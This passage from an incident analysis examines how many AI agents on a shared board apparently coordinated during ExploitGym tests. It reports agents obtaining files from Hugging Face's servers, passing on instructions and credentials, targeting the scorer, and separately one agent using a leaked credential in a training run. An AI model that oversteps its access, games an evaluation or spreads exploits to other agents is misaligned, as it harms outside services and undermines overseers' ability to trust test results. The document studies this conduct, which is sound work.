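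Common causes explain some of the agents' similar behaviour. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same internal model. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answer. METR's analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while only 25 cited an assignment or a division of work.

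Timing alone did not show whether the agents were coordinating. Early on 11 July, an agent confirmed a way to obtain files from Hugging Face's servers, and another posted instructions on the board. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. A public news item could produce a similar jump, but here the information came from an agent. At about 01:30 the next day, many agents stopped at the same moment. METR thinks that an outside process probably ended their runs, so their stopping together was not evidence of coordination.

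The strongest evidence came from tracing credentials and instructions from the agent that posted them to the agents that used them. A comparison group would have made it even stronger. Tens of thousands of OpenAI's agents took the same test without using the board, but METR's analysis covered only agents that had used it. Nobody has published how many of the others tried to reach Hugging Face on their own. Some might have, since OpenAI reports that on 13 May an agent in a training run had already used a leaked credential to search Hugging Face for a file it needed.
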